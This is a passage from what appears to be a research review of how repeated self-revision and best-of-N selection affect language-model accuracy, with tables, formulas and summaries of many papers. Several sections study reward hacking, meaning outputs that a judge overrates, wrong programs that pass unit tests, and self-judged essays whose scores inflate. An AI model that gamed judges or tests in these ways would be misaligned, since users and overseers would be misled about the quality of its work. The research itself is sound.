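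Later that year, Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models' accuracy on reasoning problems tends to fall when they revise without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had relied on the answer key to decide which answers to revise, and the improvement vanished when Huang and colleagues removed the key. With the same number of responses, voting among separate attempts also did better than revision.

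Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Instruct-of-Reflection* how much the answer key matters over several rounds of revision. They had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to two sets of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose steadily when they counted only changes from wrong to right, but as with ideal stopping, it couldn't have fallen, because they ignored changes from right to wrong. When they counted both, accuracy was unstable and fell by up to 3%.

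### The two-rate model

Let p be the chance that a round of revision repairs a wrong answer, and q the chance that it spoils a right one. If a is the share of right answers before the round, the share afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs and the losses are equal, which happens at p/(p + q). After k rounds, the distance from that level is (1 − p − q)^k times the original distance. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, accuracy develops as follows, in percent:

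| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong start | 80 | 76 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Weak start | 50 | 55 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

Even when models are twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, revision can help a model with low initial accuracy and harm one with high initial accuracy, because the stronger model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Revision raises accuracy only if p/q is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy, p is the probability of correcting a wrong answer, and q is the probability of spoiling a right one. At 50% initial accuracy, p only has to exceed q, but at 80% it has to be more than four times q, and at 95% more than 19 times.

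If the rates p and q stay constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the limit and never passes it. So if accuracy rises and then falls, the rates must have changed between rounds.

The rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones can change across a whole set of questions even if they are constant for each question. Suppose half the questions start out wrong, and in each round the model repairs 50% of the wrong answers in this group and spoils 10% of the right ones. The other half start out right, and both rates are 5%. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 82.2% after three rounds, then falls to 79.8% after six and eventually to 66.7%. As with majority voting, a mixture of questions is enough to produce a peak, in this case because the first group makes most of its gains in the early rounds while the second keeps losing accuracy slowly.

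### Measured rates

Wan and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction after one revision, which makes it possible to calculate p and q. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. The table shows what happened when four models revised their answers with the Self-Refine method. The percentages correspond to 98 problems:

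| Model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (p) | Right answers spoiled (q) | Accuracy after | p/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8% | 11 of 60 | 24 of 38 | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 27 of 81 | 11 of 17 | 33.7% | 34.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 11 of 13 | 11 of 85 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 5 of 15 | 37 of 83 | 52.0% | 42.8% |

GPT-4o changed about two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still nearly doubled because it started with so few right answers. R1 corrected the same share of its wrong answers as GPT-4o and changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell by 33 points because it started with more right answers. o3-mini's accuracy didn't change, although its answers to 22 of the 98 problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

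The last column is a prediction for many rounds and holds only if the rates stay constant. Some of the losses may also come from the scoring. In the same experiment, a method that has the model write a checklist and then revise took o3-mini from 86.7% to 0%. All 85 right answers scored as wrong after revision, and no wrong answer scored as right. Bad reasoning is unlikely to ruin every answer, so a more likely cause is that the scoring software couldn't read the format of the revised answers.

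### How well models judge their own answers

Models may spoil their answers when revising because they can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this on models ranging from small Llama models to GPT-4-turbo. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the one it judged best. In 54 of 56 tests, its pick was not significantly better than a random choice from the same answers.

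The models may still have had some judgement. Llama-2 70B improved from 44.0% to 46.2% on school mathematics by choosing, though the gain was too small to be significant. Choosing well also helps little when a model's answers to a question are mostly the same. But some models clearly chose badly. Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on general knowledge questions. These models are old, but the newer Qwen3-Next had similar trouble choosing among its three answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

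Poor judgement alone can't explain a decline, however. Suppose a model rewrites a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and each rewritten answer is right with probability r. Then

p = d · r and q = f · (1 − r)

A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones rewrites both at the same rate, so d = f and the limit p/(p + q) equals r. If 80% of its first attempts are right and its rewrites are equally accurate, accuracy stays at 80% however many answers it rewrites.

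Accuracy falls if the rewrites are worse than the first attempts. With r = 0.6 and the model rewriting 30% of all answers, p is 0.18 and q is 0.12, and accuracy moves towards 60%. Accuracy would also fall if the model were worse than chance at spotting its errors, so that it rewrote right answers more often than wrong ones. One reason a model may do worse on its second attempt is that the first attempt is now in its context.

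### Wrong drafts in the context

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong draft affects a model's next attempt. They tested 11 models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, keeping only questions that strong open models had answered correctly only some of the time. Each model answered every question 16 times from scratch and 16 times after reading one or two wrong drafts. When they supplied drafts, they told the model to check each one step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution.

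These are some of the accuracies in percent. The GPQA set has 132 questions and the set from HMMT, a mathematics competition, has 21:

| Model and test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| Nemotron-32B, GPQA | 66.8 | 49.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
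| GPT-5, HMMT 2025 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HMMT 2025 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |

Random guessing on GPQA is right 25% of the time, or 33% if the draft's wrong answer is excluded. GPT-OSS-20B scored well below both rates when given a single wrong draft. The strongest models lost much less accuracy, and some of their losses could be due to chance because the sets had only 10 to 21 questions.

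Accuracy after a wrong draft estimates p, the chance of repairing a wrong answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA, it is 17%, compared with 47% on the same questions when the model starts again without seeing the draft. This comparison doesn't measure the net effect of self-refinement, because real drafts are often right, and Cheng and colleagues found that right drafts generally help. Many of the drafts also came from models other than the one revising them.

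Telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't restore its accuracy. When the Nemotron models recognised on their own that a draft was wrong, they recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. So a model can judge its draft correctly and still write a worse answer because of that draft.

In the Game of 24, models that wrote a solution after a wrong draft reused parts of the draft's structure, though they didn't copy it outright. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. By this measure, solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were.

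Von Recum and colleagues found that models recover well from inserted errors, but they used only problems that every model could already solve. Cheng and colleagues chose problems on which strong models sometimes fail, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A wrong draft probably does the most harm when the model isn't sure how to solve the problem, which is also when it is most likely to have written one.

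Cheng and colleagues then tested repeated self-refinement with GPT-OSS-20B, using each answer as the draft for the next round. Accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, gradually declined, while the accuracy of majority voting among independent attempts steadily improved. This is good evidence that separate attempts work better than self-refinement with this model, but Cheng and colleagues chose the model because wrong drafts affected it so badly. Accuracy might not decline at all with a model like Gemini 3 Pro.

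They also tried to fix the problem by training GPT-OSS-20B on 40,000 examples of rejecting a wrong draft and starting again, and 40,000 of accepting a right one. With a wrong draft in the prompt, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it achieved without a draft. On the 2025 problems it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made less use of right drafts. In the two-rate model, both p and q rose, so the training could harm a model whose drafts are mostly right.

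### Open-ended and multiple-choice answers

The form of the answer also affects how much a model changes it. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer form. One set of questions was about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and the other was about common misconceptions. The models reviewed their earlier answers for up to five rounds.

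Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two of revision. After that, accuracy levelled off or declined, and more answers changed from right to wrong. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to semantic drift, in which repeated rewriting moves an answer away from the question. On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed their answers, so they kept the right ones but rarely corrected the wrong ones. The paper calls this logit inertia (logits are the scores a model gives the options before it picks one).

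The growing number of harmful changes is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. Even if the rates of repair and spoiling stay constant, harmful changes become more common as accuracy rises, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. Suppose each round repairs 20% of wrong answers (p = 0.2) and spoils 10% of right ones (q = 0.1). Starting from 50% accuracy, the first round repairs 10% of all answers and spoils 5%. Near the limit, each round repairs and spoils about 6.7%. Only a fall in accuracy after a rise would show that the rates had changed, and most of the measured curves were nearly flat after the first step.

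Part of the contrast may also come from the grading. Software checked whether the model had named the right multiple-choice option, while another language model graded the open-ended answers. If a model rephrases a correct answer and the grader rejects the new wording, the revision counts as harmful even though the meaning is the same. This can't happen when a model chooses the same option again. Having the grader score several paraphrases of one answer would show how often it makes this error.

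### Repeated changes to code

Programs are harder to revise than short answers because each revision has to preserve many things at once. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that experts and checking tools had found free of security flaws. They used four kinds of prompt, which asked for more speed, more features, better security or general improvement. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row with each kind of prompt, with no human changes in between. This produced 40 sequences and 400 revised programs.

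The early versions had an average of 2.1 flaws. Versions three to seven had 4.7, and versions eight to ten had 6.2. The kind of request made a large difference:

| Request | Distinct flaws in ten sequences |
|---|---|
| Add features | 158 |
| Make it faster | 124 |
| Improve it | 67 |
| Make it more secure | 38 |

One of the "improve it" sequences began with code that looked up database records safely by keeping the user's input separate from the database commands. In the second round, GPT-4o simplified the code and removed this separation. By the tenth round, an attacker could insert commands at several points in the program.

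Every program started without known flaws, so revision could add known flaws but not remove any. In the two-rate model, this corresponds to starting at 100%, where any q above zero causes a decline. The experiment therefore shows that revision introduces flaws, but not that it makes typical code less secure, since typical code has flaws to remove. The requests for features also produced larger programs, which have more places for flaws. A 10% rise in complexity was associated with a 14.3% rise in flaws, but complexity explains only part of the increase.

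The security requests are the closest to self-refinement with a clear goal. Even there, only 27% of the rounds made the program more secure on balance, and most of those came in the first three rounds. GPT-4o first added obvious protections such as input checks. Later it added unnecessary layers of encryption or replaced standard security functions with its own faulty versions. One would expect this if useful repairs run out while the model keeps making changes because the prompt asks for them.

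*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar problem in 96 sequences of revisions, also with GPT-4o. Security got worse at a rate of 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked for secure code. The paper suggests that the model balances several goals in each round and gradually gives less weight to a security requirement that exists only as a request in the prompt. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current coding agents. Those agents also usually run tests, but tests that check only whether a program works won't detect when a revision removes an input check.

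### Repeated edits to documents

More recent models also damage documents when they edit them many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of opposite instructions. For example, a model first splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs, for a total of 20 edits, and tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music and program code. Each edit ran in a new session, so the model couldn't look back at the original.

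They wrote a separate scoring program for each field. For recipes, it compares ingredients, steps and tips, and ignores harmless differences such as 0.2 kg instead of 200 g. These are the average scores, where 100 means that nothing was lost:

| Edits | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
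| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

Although the average score declines smoothly, most documents survived most pairs of edits almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. These large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had a large failure in the first two edits, and 55.2% had one by the twentieth. If every document had faced the same 13.9% risk in each pair of edits, 78% of runs would have had one after 20 edits. So some documents are much safer than others. Python code was the safest, and 17 of the 19 models edited it with practically no loss.

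Edits of this kind introduce errors but almost never repair them. If a model drops three entries from a ledger, later edits can't restore them because the information is gone. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7. Damage was also greater in larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

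The experiment doesn't test self-refinement directly, because the models were not asked to find and correct mistakes. It measures a risk of damage that every rewrite carries, including one meant to improve something else. Giving the models tools to edit files or run code made the results slightly worse, from 71.5 to 68.3 for GPT-5.4, even though the tools let them change one line and leave the rest alone. But the software was basic, and the models often chose to write out whole files anyway. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so models released since then may well do better.

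### When revision pays

If the harm comes partly from the draft, it might help to make the model think about the problem before it looks for faults in its answer. Wan and colleagues propose a method of this kind, Self-Thought. The model first writes a general description of the task, with its variables, its rules and the type of problem, and then uses that description to write a new answer. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini repaired 50 of its 60 wrong answers in this way and spoiled only two of its 38 right ones. These are the average accuracies over five tasks, in percent:

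| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

Both methods take two model calls per round, so the number of calls doesn't explain the difference. Self-Thought helped the two weaker models much more than the two reasoning models, which had fewer errors to repair and may already work out the structure of a problem before they answer. The tasks were puzzles and competition mathematics, where a description of the rules is most of what a solver needs, and it is less clear what such a description would add to an essay.

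Outside feedback can also help, mainly by protecting right answers. Liu and colleagues tested CRITIC, a method that lets a model check its work with tools such as a code interpreter. GPT-3.5 changed fewer right answers to wrong ones with CRITIC than without it, but its accuracy was still unstable over several rounds. Running a calculation shows whether the arithmetic is correct, but not whether it was the right calculation for the question. Feedback is more useful if it shows when the whole answer is right, because the model can then stop revising.

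The best recent evidence for revision comes from Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*. Their method combines sequential and parallel computation:

1. The model writes eight separate solutions.
2. It continues or rewrites each solution, criticises the result and corrects it.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has done it four times.
4. The eight final answers go to a majority vote.

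They compared this with a vote among eight unrevised solutions and with letting a separate scoring model pick one of the eight. These are the results on MATH500, in percent:

| Model | Vote, unrevised | Picked by scoring model | Revised, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 56.2 |

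Revision helped all four models, and the weakest one by far the most, as the two-rate model predicts. But the criticism itself contributed little. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%, so most of its gain came from continuing and rewriting. Some of its first solutions may have been unfinished.

The two methods also use different amounts of computation. Each solution takes one call to write and three calls in each of the four rounds, so eight solutions take 104 calls, while the plain vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate the gain per unit of extra computation, but a comparison with a plain vote that used the same total computation would be a better test.

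The final vote may also hide some harm. In the first example, revision slowly lowers accuracy from 80% to 66.7%. Suppose that every question is equally hard and has two possible answers. A vote among eight unrevised solutions would be right about 97% of the time, counting ties as half, while a vote among eight solutions with an accuracy of 66.7% would be right about 83% of the time. Because 83% is still better than a single first attempt, comparing the vote only with that attempt would hide the harm. Bilal and colleagues did compare their method with an unrevised vote, and theirs was more accurate, so revision must have helped on balance in their experiment. But they also found that individual corrections were unreliable and that the vote was needed to filter out the bad ones.

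More rounds didn't reliably increase the gain. On a smaller set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight solutions scored 25.0% after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%. With so few problems, these differences could easily be due to chance.

It is still unclear whether revision helps a model that is already right most of the time. The strongest model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained only 0.6 points over the scoring model's picks on MATH500, although it gained 6.2 on the harder OlympiadBench. A useful next experiment would give a current reasoning model about 100 calls per question and compare a plain vote among 100 attempts with eight revised solutions. Reporting how many right and wrong answers changed in each round would also let readers calculate p and q and check whether they stay constant.

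## Choosing among outputs with an imperfect judge

Separate attempts can't make one another worse, but a system can still choose badly among them. In best-of-N selection, a model makes N attempts, a judge scores each, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The judge is usually a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

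With more attempts, the highest score rises on average, but the quality of the answer that receives it may fall. This is called proxy over-optimisation, because the score is only a proxy for quality and selecting too strongly for it favours answers that the judge overrates. Unlike in overthinking and drift, the good answer is still available, but the system doesn't select it.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good and score 7, 69% are poor and score 4, and 1% are polished nonsense that the judge scores 9. The system then submits a good answer only if at least one attempt is good and none is nonsense, which has a probability of 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

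| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good answer | 30% | 50% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 72% | 53% | 28% |

Generating 128 attempts instead of one doesn't make the individual attempts worse. Extra attempts first make it likely that the set contains a good answer, and later make it likely that it also contains a rare answer that the judge overrates.

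### The formula for best-of-N

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected answers by the small judges' scores and measured their quality with the gold model. The average gain over a single attempt followed

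R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from that of a single attempt. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts the rise. The peak is at d = α/(2β). For α = 1 and β = 0.25, that is d = 2, or just under 148 attempts:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 148 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
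|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.87 | 3.16 |
| Gain R | 0 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Sixteen attempts give 90% of the possible gain. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. With 60,000 attempts, about 400 times as many as at the peak, two thirds of the gain remains.

Improving the judge moves the peak much more. Halving β would move it to d = 4, or about 24 million attempts, which is more than anyone is likely to make for one answer, so a user with a good enough judge might never see a downturn.

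Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it successfully with 60,000. Judges trained on more data gave better results. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, so the location of the peak seems to depend more on the judge than on the generator. In Restart sampling, by contrast, the stronger image model peaked earlier.

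### Why random errors aren't enough

A common explanation for the downturn is the winner's curse, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also uses. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer with the highest score probably scored so well partly because the judge overrated it.

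This explains why the winning score overstates quality, but not why quality would fall. Gao and colleagues considered a score that is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both following bell curves. An answer that scores s points above average then has an expected quality of

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

above average. This always rises with s. If quality and noise vary equally, selection gives 71% of the gain that a perfect judge would give, whatever N is. Noise of this kind wastes some of the computation but never causes a downturn.

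Quality falls only if the judge is especially wrong about the answers it scores highest, as with the polished nonsense. Khalaf and colleagues created this situation artificially with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The score matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. As N increased, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much damage a judge's errors can do. Best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single attempt. So if the judge's typical (root mean square) error on ordinary attempts is ε, its average error on the selected answers can be as large as √N · ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the selected answer falls short of an excellent one by at most

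C/N + √N · ε

where C is large if the generator rarely produces excellent answers. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 1.03 for 10 attempts, 0.19 for 159 and 0.33 for 1,000. Huang and colleagues also proved that in some cases the shortfall really does grow with √N, but this doesn't mean that it does so in typical ones.

A proposed alternative selection rule limits how strongly it favours high-scoring answers. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N increases, but quality can still drop somewhat if it starts above the guaranteed level.

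### Two corrections to the theory

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers treat as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs. Always choosing the better one gives a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, which is the most that any number of attempts can reach, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

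The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long texts. With short answers, there are soon no new outputs to choose from, so both the gain and the harm from selection level off. In the two-output example, d can't exceed 0.83, far below the peak at d = 2.

The other correction concerns a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues. They conclude that as N increases, true quality can only keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's title calls reward hacking inevitable, although the theorem allows for steady improvement.

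The theorem as stated is also too broad. In the example with polished nonsense, if one answer in 100,000 is brilliant and scores 10, and the share of nonsense is reduced to match, the chance of submitting a good or brilliant answer is 88% with 10 attempts, 1% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with a million, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A measured downturn therefore doesn't by itself rule out a later recovery, though few users could run enough attempts to reach one.

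### Recent experiments

The clearest recent downturn comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per question and selected one with OASST, a reward model from 2023. They measured true quality with an answer key, which is better evidence than another model's opinion. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A small network learned to predict the judge's internal representation of typical answers, and the system lowered an answer's score when that prediction was poor. These are the accuracies in percent:

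| Test | Judge alone, best N | Judge alone, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supports the idea that the judge makes its worst mistakes on unusual answers. On the other two tests, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the judge's score, and reached 11.9% and 22.1% at 512 attempts, so the judge's scores were evidently unreliable there. An accuracy of 1.7% is so low that formatting may have contributed, for example if the judge gave high scores to answers that never stated a clear choice.

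In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on those labels. At the best N up to 8,192, the gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of labelled pairs. If the gain followed this law exactly, 500 times as many labels, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%.

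For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, but the growth is slow either way. The theory also suggests that N can safely grow as the judge gets more data. The law describes the height of the peak but not how far quality falls after it.

The judges in these two studies are small, so it is unclear how soon over-optimisation would begin with a large current judge. Standard tests may not settle this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones may not predict how well it works in best-of-N. Many reward models also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

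### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Some systems check one attempt at a time and stop at the first that passes. For instance, a coding system can keep writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A wrong program that passes the tests is called a false positive.

On a single task, let p be the chance that an attempt is right and w the chance that it is wrong but passes the judge. If right answers always pass, an accepted answer is right with probability p/(p + w), however many attempts came before it. Extra attempts make the system more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right.

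With a mixture of tasks, accepted answers become less reliable on average. Let half the tasks be easy, with p = 50% and w = 2%, and half hard, with p = 1% and w = 4%. These are percentages of all tasks:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 25.5 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.0 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Right minus wrong | 22.5 | 32.6 | 38.2 | 26.9 | 16.3 |

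The system solves most of the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where most passing answers are wrong. The number of right answers never falls, so more attempts do net harm only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In the last row, each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, and five attempts are best.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in real programs. The models could use the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The researchers then checked the programs that passed against a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. The ordinary tests contained only whole numbers, so a program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed them.

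When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. But false positives increased much more slowly with extra attempts for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Weaker models also produced more false positives. For some of them, the programs that passed the ordinary tests were right less often than a single, unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy. These models are now old, but the argument applies to any checker that accepts wrong answers.

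Mathematics has a similar problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks and found that the automatic grades were too high regardless of the number of attempts. False positives were more common on harder problems.

### Exact checkers

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, so w is zero. The chance of success after K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^K, which never falls as K grows. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the overall chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% after 10,000.

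Returns still diminish, and they are zero if the model can't find the proof. A checker that sometimes rejects valid proofs or runs out of time does less damage than one that accepts invalid ones, because the model can try again. The main limitation, as Stroebl and colleagues note, is that most fields have no exact checker. Even in mathematics, the proof assistant guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what it should.

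### Rising scores in a revision loop

A judge's score can also become misleading when a model revises a single draft. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people also rated each version by the same criteria, without seeing the others.

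The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of ratings. Human ratings for depth of ideas, detail and style levelled off after one round or declined towards the end. The two-rate model of revision can describe such a decline, but anyone who relied on the judge's scores here would miss it.

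Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots, so the essay drifts towards something that both rate too highly. One of their own results counts against this. When the same model judged each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited the model's blind spots, this judge should have overrated them too. Perhaps a judge that can see several rounds of feedback and revision gives the latest version a higher score because it has been revised.

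That explanation is also incomplete, because the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if the judge saw more than the author did. With GPT-4 the effect was weaker, and human ratings were rising again by the end. Both models are old, but showing the judge only the current draft is an easy precaution.

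### Searching for better starting noise

Ma and colleagues used a form of best-of-N for images, searching over starting noises. They compared several judges on 200 varied prompts, using the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Each image took 30 network calls without a search. The search added 2,880 calls per image, enough for 96 candidates.

One judge predicts how attractive people find a picture (the aesthetic score), and another, CLIPScore, measures how well it matches the prompt. ImageReward predicts overall preference, and the combined judge averages the rankings of all three. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took no part in the selection, gave each picture an overall grade out of 100:

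| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting pictures with each judge raised that judge's own score the most. Selecting for attractiveness made pictures match the prompt slightly less well, and selecting for the match made them slightly less attractive. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, but the overall grade rose in every case, so the effect was more of a trade-off than a net loss.

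The best judge also depended on the task. On a second set of prompts, which tested whether pictures had the right colours, textures and arrangement, ImageReward did better than the combined judge. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered the texture result from 0.629 without search to 0.583.

Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem when they kept the ImageNet pictures that a classifier most confidently assigned to the right category. The pictures became easier to recognise but less varied as the search grew. The classifier scores one picture at a time, so its scores don't measure how alike the selected pictures are. Searching only near each starting noise reduced the problem, because the candidates couldn't all move towards the same kind of picture.

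A longer search may also find pictures that exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that someone could use its results to attack scoring models, though developers could also use those results to train better scoring models.

Extra computation can also go into judging each candidate more carefully. Some image-editing systems save computation by judging candidates after only a few denoising steps. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) notes that the images are often still noisy at that point, and that judging them later is more accurate but takes more computation.

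### Majority voting

A majority vote needs no judge, so there is no score to over-optimise. But as in the example by Chen and colleagues, adding votes makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered over many other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is right about 11% of the time, and adding votes brings this towards zero. If the common wrong answer comes up only 20% of the time and the right answer still comes up 30% of the time, the vote among 100 attempts is right about 92% of the time.

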